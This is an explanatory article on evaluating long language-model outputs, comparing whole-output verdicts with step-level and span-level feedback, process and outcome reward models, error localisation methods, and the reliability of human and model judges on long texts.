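# Judging long outputs as a whole: why errors are hard to assess and locate, and how step-level and post-hoc correction compare

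## Where feedback can enter, and the case against judging only the whole output

A large language model writes one small piece of text at a time, choosing each piece based on everything it has already written. It produces a one-line reply the same way it produces a proof, a research report or a chain of reasoning thousands of words long. The easiest way to judge the result is to give the finished text a single verdict, which can be a score, a label of right or wrong, or a preference for one answer over another. Many researchers think this works badly for long texts. They have proposed checking each step while the model is still writing, or reviewing the text piece by piece once it is complete.

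The question matters for the oversight of AI systems because people and automated evaluators now have to judge long pieces of work that they could not easily have produced themselves. *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions to maths problems, written by open models of the time, which experts with doctoral-level training searched for the first mistake. On the hardest problems, 51.8% of the solutions that reached the right final answer contained a wrong step, and a checker that looks only at final answers would pass all of them. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give this as their safety reason for studying the reasoning as well as the result. Developers can easily filter out wrong answers, but this filter misses bad reasoning behind a right answer.

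### Who does what, and when

The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) describes correction systems in terms of three roles. A generator takes an input and produces an output. A critic examines the input and the complete or partial output, then returns feedback. A reviser uses the input, output and feedback to produce a new output. One model can fill all three roles under different prompts, but the critic can also be a person, a separately trained model, or a tool such as a code interpreter or search engine. The feedback is usually either a number or prose. A number is easy to use in search or training but gives the reviser little information about what to change, while prose can include a description of the fault and a suggested repair.

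Feedback can act at three times. During training, it changes the model's weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training then pushes the generator towards outputs that score well. People without access to the weights can only apply feedback during or after generation. During generation, feedback affects which text the model produces next, or which of several texts it keeps, without changing the weights. After generation, a reviser works on a complete draft, often over several rounds, which is called post-hoc correction. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026) still sort the field this way in *FACTCORRECTOR*.

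### One wrong step, judged three ways

One problem in the collection of Zheng and colleagues asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A model's solution runs, in short:

1. The cosine function repeats every 360°.
2. Subtracting 360° from 568° gives cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. Since cos θ = cos(180° − θ), it follows that cos 208° = cos(−28°).
4. The cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

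This gives n = 28, but the right answer is 152. The identity in step 3 is missing a minus sign, because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ.

Output-level feedback is one judgement of the complete solution, here "wrong". Step-level feedback judges each step given the steps before it, so it approves steps 1 and 2 and rejects step 3. A model trained to give output-level scores is called an outcome reward model, and one trained to give step-level scores is called a process reward model. Span-level feedback judges a marked stretch of text, which need not match a step. An annotator would underline only the false identity in the line. Error localisation means finding the faulty step or span, whoever does it.

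Spans suit ordinary prose, which has no numbered steps. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked workers to mark each faulty span in paragraph-length answers to factual questions and label the type of fault. The workers seldom agreed on the exact boundaries of a span, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error. The team therefore used whole sentences as the unit for factual errors and parts of sentences for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence.

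### Why annotators usually stop at the first error

Step 4 of the cosine solution is hard to label. It is true on its own, since cos(−28°) equals cos 28°, but it only carries forward a quantity that should not have appeared. Zheng and colleagues give a simpler example in which a solution finds x = 2 when x should be 3. The algebra that follows may be correct but still use the wrong value. To avoid disputes over such steps, they asked annotators to mark only the earliest error.

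*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines this formally by labeling each prefix, which is the question together with the first t steps. The label is 1 if the prefix contains a logical error and 0 otherwise. Once a prefix contains an error, so does every longer prefix. The labels for the cosine solution are therefore 0, 0, 1, 1, and the only unknown is where they switch from 0 to 1.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) uses the same rule for practical reasons. Having annotators stop at the first mistake allows a fairer comparison between training on step labels and training on whole-solution labels. Both kinds of label then carry the same information about correct solutions, and for incorrect ones the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. The rule also keeps the labeling effort similar, because without an answer key, an annotator has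 to find a mistake anyway before calling a solution wrong.

Papers define "first error" differently, though. Uesato and colleagues asked for the first major mistake, meaning a step that either states something incorrect or has to be undone before the solution can succeed, so a true statement that leads to a dead end counts. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), the first error is the earliest step that commits to a false claim, even if a later step did more to produce the wrong answer. *STEPS* (2026) instructs its annotating model to mark up to three root causes per solution and to skip anything that merely follows from an earlier mistake. A critic trained with one definition and tested with another can look worse than it is.

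A more serious difficulty comes from models that reason at length and backtrack to correct their own mistakes. If every step after the first error counts as wrong, so does the recovery. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) replaces this convention with two rules. A step that builds on a mistake is incorrect (error propagation), and a step that repairs the mistake or starts a new, sound approach is correct (error cessation). Under the labelling prompt in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a later paragraph is likewise rejected for an earlier mistake only if it relies on that mistake.

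Yang and colleagues also measured the effect of the older convention. They tested three openly available process reward models on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. One set had no errors, and the other contained mistakes that were corrected later in the solution. The best model classified 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the self-corrected ones as correct, while the weakest classified 79% and 27% as correct. Some of that drop may be a matter of definition, since a scorer trained to check every step should mark down a solution that contains a wrong one. But using such a scorer to pick answers from a modern reasoning model will discard good ones.

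### The objection to generate-then-rank

The simplest form of output-level feedback is generate-then-rank, also known as best-of-N. The generator writes N complete solutions to the same problem, the critic scores each one, and the system either keeps the highest-scoring one or lets the solutions vote on the answer, weighted by score. Uesato and colleagues used 96 solutions per problem.

Pan and colleagues raise three objections to giving feedback only on the whole output. Such feedback is too coarse to "pin-point the exact error locations". The quality of a long output can be hard to assess. The model also cannot correct itself while writing, because it gets no feedback until it has finished.

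They cite no measurements for any of these complaints, which differ in how much they damage the method. A system that only chooses among finished candidates doesn't need to locate their errors, as long as it ranks them correctly. The missing location matters when somebody wants to repair an answer or train a model on its mistakes. It also matters when every candidate contains an error, as often happens on hard problems, because the top-ranked candidate is then only the least bad. The complaint about length is that critics score long texts less reliably, which may be true of some critics and not others. The complaint about waiting follows from the design. If the cosine solution had gone on for forty more steps, the generator would have based all forty on the false identity before any critic checked it.

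Pan and colleagues describe a remedy called feedback-guided decoding. The system splits the output into steps, and after each step the critic scores the candidates for that step, given the problem and the earlier steps. A search procedure then decides which candidates to continue. Beam search, for example, keeps the few best partial solutions at every step and drops the rest. In the cosine example, a competent critic would reject the false identity as soon as it appeared, and the model would try a different third step.

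In principle this answers all three complaints, but an early trial was less encouraging. When Uesato and colleagues used their reward model to choose after every step instead of among complete solutions, the final-answer error rose by 1–2%. This was a side experiment on school arithmetic, where solutions are short and the supposed problems with judging whole outputs should be mildest, so it is weak evidence about long texts.

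### When feedback comes, and how fine it is

Pan and colleagues classify generate-then-rank as generation-time correction, alongside feedback-guided decoding, because the selection happens before the user receives anything and does not change the model's weights. But the label then covers two quite different procedures, since the critic in generate-then-rank evaluates only finished texts. The label is more useful when reserved for systems that intervene step by step, with generate-then-rank named separately.

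The classification also shows that the timing of feedback and its fineness are separate choices. Every combination exists:

| When feedback acts | On the whole output | On steps or spans |
|---|---|---|
| During training | One reward for a complete answer | Separate rewards for sentences or parts of sentences |
| During generation | Generate-then-rank | Feedback-guided decoding |
| After generation | General advice on a draft | A list of the false claims in a draft |

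The method of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues belongs in the bottom right corner. Their critic splits the complete answer into short factual claims, looks up evidence for each, and gives the reviser the claims that appear false or unsupported, along with the evidence against the false ones. This feedback comes as late as possible but still shows where the suspected errors are. The complaint that whole-output judgement does not pinpoint errors is therefore an argument against giving the finished text only a single score, not against waiting until the text is complete.

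A method can also combine step-level scoring with generate-then-rank selection. Lightman and colleagues trained a model to score each step, multiplied the step scores into a single score for the solution, and used it to pick the best of many finished solutions. Pan and colleagues list this work under feedback-guided decoding, which is easy to do if one assumes that step scores must be used to steer generation.

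### The opposite argument: some texts make sense only when complete

Pan and colleagues argue against waiting for the end of the output, but they give a reason to wait when they turn to post-hoc correction. Step-by-step steering works only as well as the critic can judge unfinished text, and they doubt that it can do so accurately for some tasks, such as summarisation. Halfway through, a summary may not have mentioned the article's main finding, and the next sentence may supply it. A critic that penalises the omission at that point is penalising the order of presentation. An early check could still catch some faults in a summary, such as an invented fact in the second sentence, which is false whatever comes after it.

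The annotation scheme of Wu and colleagues shows the same split in practice. They wanted feedback as local as possible and got it for irrelevance and factual error, but they had workers apply the label for missing information to the whole answer. An omission is easier to place in mathematics, where the instructions in *STEPS* are to mark the segment just before the gap. That works because the next line of a proof needs the missing piece, whereas a report that leaves out a relevant study has no particular sentence where the study should have been.

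In tasks at the other extreme, the system can test a fragment of the output. When a model translates a question into a database query, the system can run part of the query and see whether it makes sense. In their revised survey, published in a journal in 2024, Pan, Saxon and colleagues attribute the success of generation-time methods on this task largely to the ease of defining such intermediate feedback.

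A finished text is hard to judge because it is long, but judging it earlier means judging an incomplete text, which is also hard. These arguments alone do not show which difficulty is greater for a given critic and kind of error. Pan and colleagues did not claim to know, and they note in both versions of their survey that the field still lacked a comprehensive comparison of the correction strategies.

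## Why one verdict does not say where the error is

If an output passes only when every step is right, a reader can infer from a failure only that at least one step is wrong. For an output of 20 steps, a failure is consistent with 2²⁰ − 1 patterns of right and wrong steps, a little over a million.

### Twenty steps with a 5% error rate

Suppose each of the 20 steps has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The output passes with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The pass/fail label is close to an even split, so it provides about 0.94 bits. Finding the position of the first error, or learning that there is none, takes about 3.67 bits on average.

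The verdict shows whether an output contains an error but gives almost no information about where it is. After a failure, about 4.3 bits of uncertainty remain about the position of the first error, nearly as much as if all 20 positions were equally likely. The first error is most likely to be at step 1, because no earlier step could have gone wrong, but the probability is only 7.8%, compared with 2.9% for step 20. The average failed output contains about 1.6 wrong steps and 18.4 right ones, and the verdict gives no reason to think any one step is more likely to be wrong than another.

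A finer score for the whole output wouldn't help much in locating errors. If a judge reported that 3 of the 20 steps were wrong, there would still be 1,140 ways to choose the three. It helps far more to ask whether everything up to step 10 is right. Anyone who can answer questions like this can halve the range each time and find the first error in at most five questions.

Real errors tend to cluster at the hard steps, so someone who knows the task can guess where the error is better than these figures suggest, using knowledge that the verdict doesn't provide. A critic may also notice the error while reading but report only "fail", which leaves its location out of the feedback.

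### Right answers from wrong steps

So far a pass has meant that every step is right, but in practice the label usually records only whether the final answer is right. In the cosine problem from the previous section, the model dropped a minus sign and got 28 instead of 152. If it had then claimed that cos 28° = cos 152°, the second missing minus sign would have cancelled the first, and the solution would have passed with two false steps.

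On the hardest problems that Zheng and colleagues collected, about half of the solutions with right answers contained a wrong step. A system that learns from final-answer labels will treat those wrong steps as correct. More labels of this kind won't fix the problem if a wrong step reliably leads to the right answer, because the labels will never count against it.

### What happens when every step gets the same reward

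Training a model on whole-output verdicts requires working out which steps led to each verdict. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, call this the credit assignment problem. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, note that the problem gets harder as sequences get longer, since many combinations of actions could have produced the same result.

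The 20-step example shows how weak the signal is. Suppose a training method scores each output 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, subtracts the average score of 0.36, and assigns the result to every step in that output. It then makes steps with positive scores more likely and steps with negative scores less likely. A correct step gets a positive score only if the other 19 steps are also correct, which happens 38% of the time. In the other 62% of cases, the method penalises a correct step for a mistake elsewhere.

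On average, the scores have the correct sign. A right step averages +0.019, and a wrong step always gets −0.36. But a right step's score varies between outputs with a standard deviation of about 0.48, so it takes around 660 outputs for the random error in its average to shrink to the size of the average itself. With 40 steps at the same error rate, it takes about 2,600.

A wrong step is easier to catch when it recurs across many outputs. In this idealised example, an output with a wrong step never passes, while one with a given right step passes 38% of the time. If ten outputs share a right step, the chance that all ten fail is under 1%. Ten failures among outputs that share a step are therefore enough to locate an error that one verdict could not. This works only if the step recurs in different contexts, and the theoretical dispute about step labels is largely about when that happens.

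### The case that step labels are not fundamentally needed

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, in one setting, learning from verdicts on whole outputs (outcome supervision) is not much harder than learning from judgements of steps (process supervision). The received view was that it is inherently harder. In their setting, the learner has a fixed collection of outputs from an older model and the total reward for each, but never sees the step rewards that add up to that total. The learner also has a set of candidate functions for scoring steps, including the true one.

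Their method looks for the step-scoring function whose totals best match the observed totals. It then uses this function to fill in the missing step rewards, and hands the completed data to any algorithm designed for step-level rewards. If J(π) is the true average reward of a new policy π (a rule for choosing the next step) and Ĵ(π) is the estimate, then with high probability

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / N)

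Here H is the number of steps, N the number of outputs, |R| the number of candidate functions, and δ the allowed chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage and is the largest factor by which the new policy takes any given step in any given situation more often than the old one did.

Surprisingly, C counts single steps rather than whole sequences. Matching totals could hide large errors that cancel, with one step scored far too high and another far too low. The proof limits this by looking at situations that many outputs pass through, like a junction in a maze that people reach by many routes and leave by many others. If the estimate were too high for some routes into the junction and accurate for the rest, the error on any given route out could not cancel both, so some totals would be wrong. So if the totals match well, the errors before each well-visited junction must be nearly the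 same for every route in, and the errors after it nearly the same for every route out.

However, nearly constant errors can remain. If every score at step 3 is ten points too high and every score at step 4 is ten points too low, all the totals stay the same. Jia and colleagues guarantee that the learner can rank new policies by their total reward, which is what training requires. They don't guarantee that the recovered score for each step is right, which someone would need to find the error in a particular proof.

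The coverage assumption is also harder to satisfy for text. In a maze, many routes share a junction. When a language model writes, the situation at each point is everything written so far, so two outputs share a situation only if they are identical up to that point. In a section on a method for learning from preferences, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that step coverage then essentially becomes coverage of whole sequences, which can be a very large number. If a new model is twice as likely as the old one to choose a particular option at each of 20 steps, it produces that full sequence 2²⁰ times as often, or about a million times. The comparison between the two forms of supervision still holds, because in the worst case step labels need the same coverage. But the bound no longer guarantees that a realistic number of outputs is enough for either.

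### What the theorem leaves open

"Not much harder" here means harder by at most a polynomial factor in length, some fixed power of H. That factor can still be large. The error in the bound above grows with H^(3/2) and shrinks with the square root of N, so keeping it constant requires N to grow with H³. For 20 steps, that is a factor of 8,000. This is an upper limit, and the N actually needed may be far smaller.

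*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) constructs a problem that shows why length should make it harder to learn from a single verdict. At every step, the learner chooses between two actions, one of which has a slightly higher reward, by an amount Δ. The learner sees only an all-or-nothing outcome at the end, whose probability depends on the total reward. Switching one action to the better one changes that probability by Δ/H, where H is the number of steps. With 20 steps and Δ = 0.2, the change is one percentage point, and detecting a change that small in a coin's bias takes on the order of ten thousand tosses.

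When the learner gathers its own data as it goes, an algorithm from Chen and colleagues needs only about H times as many attempts as a standard algorithm with step rewards, as long as a single data distribution could cover every policy under consideration. The learner has to estimate the step rewards and plan its exploration together. If it first fits a reward model to the totals and then uses it to explore, it can get stuck collecting data that never reveals the model's mistakes.

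They also construct a family of problems where learning from the total reward is much harder than learning from step rewards. Each problem has only two steps, and its rewards depend on d unknown numbers. With step rewards, an algorithm can learn in a number of attempts that grows roughly as d², but any algorithm that sees only the total needs a number that grows exponentially in d. Rewards that are easy to learn separately can therefore be hard to learn from their sum. Length is not the only source of difficulty, and there is no general theorem that outcome feedback is as good as step labels.

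### The claim of an n/ln n gap

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) compares two ways to train a verifier that reads a chain of reasoning and decides whether it reaches the right answer. Guo claims that for a chain of n steps, learning from final-answer labels takes more examples than learning from step labels by a factor of order n/ln n. The value of n/ln n is about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100.

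The claim depends on a condition called chain non-redundancy, which requires two models that give the same final answers equally often but differ in their intermediate steps. Guo argues that almost any practical collection of models satisfies it, and that the gap disappears when the condition fails. The intuition behind the proof is reasonable. If 20 models have identical success rates but each has one unusually weak step in a different place, final-answer labels look the same for all 20. A learner then has to search for the weak step, whereas step labels reveal it directly.

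However, neither the theorem's proof nor the appendix establishes a gap of order n/ln n, though one may exist. In the theorem, the verifier's error is at most d·n·ln(T/n)/T with step labels and at least d·n·ln(T)/T with final-answer labels, where n is the number of steps, T is the number of examples and d measures the complexity of the verifiers. Dividing the second bound by the first cancels the factor n and leaves ln(T)/ln(T/n), which is close to 1 once T is much larger than n. The appendix uses different bounds and gets a ratio of at least order 1/ln T, which does not show any advantage for step labels. It then states the result as T/ln T, which depends on the number of examples rather than the number of steps.

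The experimental support is limited too. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, Guo reports that final-answer labels required 4.8 ± 0.3 times as many examples as step labels did. The formula predicts 5.4 for the average chain length of 14.3 steps, or 4.1 after allowing for mistakes in the step labels. The result is evidence that step labels saved examples in that experiment, but it doesn't test how the saving grows with length, since a ratio of n/3 would fit a single measurement just as well. The 6.7 figure is a prediction for 20 steps, although one remark in the thesis describes it as measured.

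Even if Guo is right about the size of the gap, it doesn't contradict the result of Jia and colleagues. A factor of n/ln n is well within their polynomial bound. For 20 steps, the factor is 6.7, while the bound would allow 8,000. The tasks also differ. One is to learn a policy that earns high rewards, given good coverage, and the other is to learn a verifier when the models differ in hidden ways. Together, the results are compatible with step labels providing a useful saving without being indispensable, but they don't show how large that saving is for a real language model.

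### Estimating step labels by trying out continuations

Text outputs seldom share the same step by chance, but a system can generate several that do. It cuts an output off after step t, has a model write several continuations of that prefix, called rollouts, and counts how many reach the right answer. The fraction that succeed estimates the chance of success from that prefix. Repeating this for every prefix turns whole-output verdicts into a score for each step.

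In the 20-step example, the chance of success is 36% before the first step. It rises to 60% after ten right steps and 63% after eleven, because fewer steps remain that could go wrong. If the eleventh step is wrong, it drops to zero. A drop in the chance of success, rather than a low value, therefore marks the error. A rule that rejected every step with a chance of success below 50% would reject the first six steps of a flawless solution.

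Jia and colleagues prove that the change in expected success a step brings about, known as its advantage, is a valid reward for training, meaning that the policy that maximises it is also best for the original goal. The expected success after the step, known as its Q-value, is not always a valid reward. In a problem they construct, training on Q-values produces a policy that falls short of the best one by at least a third of the maximum reward. Adding up Q-values rewards a path for passing through promising positions, even if it ends in a worse one.

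*The Weakest Link Tells It All* objects that rollouts score a step by what the model does afterwards, not by whether the step is correct. A strong model may recover from a wrong step, and a weak model may fail after a correct one. Suppose a system runs eight rollouts after a correct first step in a 20-step solution and calls the step wrong if none succeeds. If the model has a 5% error rate per step, the system mislabels the first step about 2% of the time. At a 15% error rate, it mislabels the same step 69% of the time. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, since running eight rollouts from each of 20 prefixes means generating 160 continuations for one solution.

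### Learning the location without rollouts

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* instead uses multiple-instance learning, which trains a model to classify the members of a group when only the group as a whole is labeled. For example, a pathologist might label a whole tissue slide as abnormal, and the model has to find the abnormal region. Here, each group is a solution and its members are the solution's prefixes. A solution is wrong if at least one of its prefixes contains an error.

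The model reads a solution and estimates the probability p_t that each prefix t contains an error. A pooling rule combines these probabilities into a single prediction for the solution, and training pushes that prediction towards the known verdict. Using the largest p_t as the prediction failed in preliminary experiments because the last prefix is the whole solution, so the model could predict the verdict from that prefix alone. It gave meaningless values to all the earlier prefixes and became an ordinary outcome reward model.

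The researchers replaced the maximum with a weighted average in which the weight of each prefix is proportional to e^(p_t/α). The constant α, called the temperature, controls how strongly the weights favour prefixes with high error probabilities. If the model gives the four prefixes of the cosine solution error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the pooled prediction is 0.65 with α = 1 and 0.89 with α = 0.2. The plain average would be 0.5 and the maximum 0.9. Every prefix now influences the prediction, so training pushes the model to assess the early ones properly.

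The first two prefixes belong to a failed solution, so the model has to learn from other solutions that they are fine. Correct beginnings also occur in successful solutions, and giving them a high error probability would make the predictions for those solutions worse. The theory behind the method explicitly assumes that correct prefixes do not occur almost exclusively in wrong solutions. Under that assumption, and with a small enough α, the ideal solution to the training problem gives every prefix its true label. This is the earlier point about recurrence, except that the model has to recognise similar prefixes instead of seeing identical ones.

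To measure how well this works, the researchers trained models on final-answer labels alone and tested them on Zheng and colleagues' collection. The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: how often the model finds the exact first error in a faulty solution, and how often it recognises a solution without errors. A model with 40% accuracy on both would score 40.

| How the training assigned credit | Average score, 3-billion-parameter model | Average score, 7-billion-parameter model |
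|---|---|---|
| Same credit for every step (ImplicitPRM) | 30.9 | 32.5 |
| Labels from rollouts (Math-Shepherd, SCAN, OmegaPRM) | 21.8–25.9 | 27.8–30.8 |
| Ranking of steps, using rollouts (PQM) | 30.2 | 38.1 |
| Multiple-instance learning | 37.6 | 40.2 |

The multiple-instance method has the best average for both models, which is direct evidence that a model can learn something about where errors are from whole-output verdicts. But for the larger model, its lead over PQM is small, and PQM scored higher on the two hardest sets of problems. The comparison also relied on some step labels, because the researchers chose α by checking scores on one of the four test sets. The best of these models scores around 40 points and still misjudges a large share of solutions.

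Another experiment suggests that some of the remaining error comes from noise in final-answer labels, which count a solution as correct if its answer is right, even when a step is wrong. The researchers took solutions with human step labels, reduced those labels to one verdict per solution, and trained a model only on the verdicts. Any solution with a wrong step counted as wrong, even if its answer was right, which removed a source of noise the paper identifies in final-answer labels. With the best temperature, the model came close to one trained on all the step labels. The experiment also used a different model and different data, so it can't show how much of the gap this noise explains.

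All these methods need many verdicts on related outputs and an easy way to get them. Both are available in mathematics, because a program can compare final answers. Someone with a single rejected research report has only one verdict, which doesn't show where the error is. They could have a model rewrite the report many times from the third paragraph onwards, but each new version would also have to be judged.

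## Why long outputs are hard to judge as a whole

Pan and colleagues' second complaint is that the quality of a long output is hard to assess. If they are right, a single verdict would be unreliable even for choosing among finished outputs. Testing this requires finding out whether judges do worse on long texts and whether length is the reason.

### Judging summaries whole and clause by clause

Researchers who build systems for long texts often skip human evaluation. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LONGEVAL*, surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more and found that 73% included no human evaluation of the long summaries. Of the 44 that included one, 37 used judgements of the whole summary, and only 12 reported how well the judges agreed.

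The team then had people judge the faithfulness of the same 120 summaries in two ways. Faithfulness is how far the source document supports the summary's claims. The summaries were of science fiction stories or biomedical articles, and were typically a little over 200 words long. In the first method, three people rated each summary as a whole. In the second, three people marked each clause as supported or unsupported, and the score was the share of supported clauses.

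On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between judges averaged 14.0 points for ratings of whole summaries and 7.8 for the clause-based scores. The gap was widest for the stories (18.5 against 6.8) and narrowest for a set of biomedical summaries by models that the team had prevented from copying six words in a row (11.7 against 9.3).

Judging every clause takes a lot of time, so the team also tested judging a random half of them. These scores ranked the summaries much as the full scores did, with a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.89, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. However, the standard deviation rose by 30–40%. On the biomedical summaries, clause-level judging lost its advantage when judges covered 30% of the clauses or fewer, and whole-summary ratings then varied less.

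### Why closer agreement doesn't prove greater accuracy

Averaging many judgements reduces variation by itself. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses, and each judge has a one-in-ten chance of departing from the usual verdict on each clause, independently of the other clauses. A single clause judgement has a standard deviation of 30 points on the 100-point scale, about twice the variation in the whole-summary ratings. The average of 20 such judgements has a standard deviation of 30/√20, or about 6.7 points, which is lower than the 7.8 that Krishna and colleagues measured, even though no judge in this example is especially careful.

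The experiment with half the clauses fits this explanation. Averaging half as many independent judgements should raise the standard deviation by 41%, which is close to the 30–40% observed. The match is only rough, because each judge got a different random half, which adds some variation.

The two methods used different judges and scoring systems as well as units of different sizes. Whole-summary judges used a scale from 1 to 100 for the stories and a five-point scale for the biomedical articles, while clause judges answered yes or no. On a rating scale, one judge's 60 may mean "a few errors" and another's "mostly wrong", while a clause-based 60 always means that the judge found support for 60% of the clauses. Clause-based scores are therefore easier to compare, but they give every clause the same weight, so a summary of a detective story that names the wrong murderer and gets 19 minor details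 right would score 95. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that some clauses may matter more than others.

Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order, so the whole-summary ratings were enough to identify the best one, though with a wider margin of error.

In one experiment, the team measured accuracy by planting errors such as swapped names and negations in 50 clauses and mixing them with 50 correct ones. Judges who saw each clause highlighted classified 93% correctly. The team ran no matching test on whole summaries, so the study can't show whether judges are more accurate on single clauses. Accuracy also depended heavily on the judge. On a similar screening test, where guessing gives 50%, freelancers with professional writing experience scored 90%, while workers from a general crowdsourcing site scored 62%.

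*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) tested the effect of length on accuracy more directly by having participants read a language model's answer and decide whether to accept it. When the answer was wrong, the estimated chance that a participant rejected it was 54% for medium-length answers, 31% for long ones and 25% for short ones. People's ability to catch errors therefore doesn't decline steadily as answers get longer.

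### Some questions need the whole answer

Faithfulness suits clause-by-clause judgement because a judge can compare each clause with the source. *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested criteria other than faithfulness. Six physicians judged 300 answers to patients' questions, sometimes rating whole answers and sometimes single sentences. The same physicians used both methods, which removes one weakness of the earlier comparison.

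The team measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what random labelling would produce. Agreement on whether the answer was medically correct rose from 0.74 for whole answers to about 0.9 for single sentences. Agreement on whether it was relevant to the question fell from 0.71 to about 0.3. A sentence of background may be padding or may prepare for the advice that follows, and a physician who rates it alone has to guess which.

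Part of the rise in agreement on correctness may come from the physicians marking nearly every sentence correct. The agreement measure assumes that random labellers use all the labels equally often. Physicians who ignored the content and marked a random 95% of sentences correct, dividing the rest between the other two labels, would still score about 0.86.

The physicians' scores also depended on whether they judged whole answers or sentences. When they judged whole answers, those written by doctors received 0.78 out of 1 for correctness, against 0.92 and 0.93 for answers from two language models. When they judged sentences, the doctors' answers received 0.99 and the models' 0.98 and 0.93. Bologna and colleagues suspect that the models' longer and more elaborate answers looked more correct than they were. If so, judging whole answers introduced a bias that reversed the ranking, and more agreement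 among the judges would not have corrected it. The answers averaged only 106 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), so this can happen even when a text isn't very long.

### Model judges on outputs of 9,000 tokens

Developers increasingly use language models as judges because they are cheaper and faster than people. Most tests of these judges use short texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists seven earlier benchmarks whose outputs average between 94 and 446 tokens. It introduces LongJudgeBench, whose outputs average 9,250 tokens and come with human judgements to compare with the models' judgements.

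The eight judges came from seven models, one of which was run both with and without extended reasoning. None of the models was made by Anthropic or Google. Each judge worked under four conditions: with no aid, with a rubric (a list of criteria), with a reference such as an expert's report or the correct answer, and with both a rubric and a reference. For chains of reasoning, accuracy is how often the judge correctly decides whether the final answer is right. For the other tasks, it is how often the judge's preference between two outputs matches the human preference.

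Mean accuracy over the 32 combinations was 0.56. The best was 0.67, for Qwen3-Max with references, and only 12 combinations exceeded 0.60. Averages over the eight judges, calculated from the published results, show how much the benefit of each aid depends on the task:

| Task | Mean length in tokens | No aid | Rubric | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports, plain text | 18,013 | 55% | 71% | 63% |
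| Research reports, original layout | 10,131 | 42% | 48% | 42% |
| Scientific surveys, structure | 28,758 | 55% | 62% | 61% |
| Scientific surveys, content | 28,758 | 58% | 49% | 54% |
| Creative writing | 3,509 | 58% | 58% | none available |
| Reasoning, final answer right or wrong | 3,053 | 55% | 55% | 82% |
| Medical reviews, insight | 4,764 | 52% | 48% | 50% |

Outside creative writing, references raised judges' mean accuracy from 0.53 to 0.59, but about three-quarters of that gain came from the reasoning task. In that task, the reference is the correct answer, so the judge can compare two answers instead of solving the problem. On the other tasks, references added about two percentage points on average. Rubrics helped most with plain-text research reports but lowered accuracy on the content of surveys and the insight of medical reviews. Judges given both references and rubrics were slightly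 less accurate than those given references alone (0.579 against 0.587).

Human disagreement also limits how well a judge can score, because a judge that disagrees with a disputed human label is not always wrong. For the plain-text research reports, the experts' agreement with one another was 68%, close to the judges' accuracy with a rubric, although the two percentages may not measure quite the same thing. *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (2024) also found low agreement when medical annotators compared long answers on separate criteria.

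### How ties affect the comparison with chance

Chen and colleagues compare their mean of 0.56 with the 0.5 expected from choosing randomly between two outputs. That comparison is fair only if the judge always chooses one. For the research reports, the judge scores each report separately, and the benchmark then converts the scores into preferences. If the judge gives two reports the same score, the tie counts as wrong unless the experts' scores are also tied. The experts' scores should seldom tie, because they are averages over several people and qualities.

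If ties count as errors, a judge that ties on 30% of pairs and guesses at random on the rest would have an accuracy of 35%. If it instead got two-thirds of the rest right, its accuracy would be 47%, which looks worse than chance even though the judge is usually right when it makes a choice.

This can make a large difference. On the plain-text research reports, GPT-4o-mini was 38% accurate without aids, but its scores had a rank correlation of +0.23 with the experts' scores. With no ties, 38% accuracy would have meant a correlation of −0.23. GPT-4o-mini therefore ranked reports better than chance, and its low accuracy must come from ties or from failed judgements, which Chen and colleagues also count as errors. A judgement fails when the report is too long for the judge to read or the judge refuses to score it.

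Most tests in *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) give the judge four responses, one of which is labelled the best. GPT-4.1 picked the right one 75% of the time when it saw all four together, but 53% of the time when it scored each one separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 74% to 41%. The researchers attribute these drops to identical scores, since any tie between the best response and another counted as a failure.

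In practice, a system would break ties at random and get half of them right. Counting each tie as half right would make 0.5 a fair baseline, so the mean of 0.56 probably understates how well these judges rank long texts. Frequent ties are still a weakness in a critic used for generate-then-rank.

### What misleads a model judge

When a judge compares two outputs, their order can affect which one it picks. Chen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted how often the judge picked the same position both times, and so a different text each time. GPT-4o-mini did this on 79% of the creative-writing pairs, and GPT-5.2 on 56% of the medical reviews.

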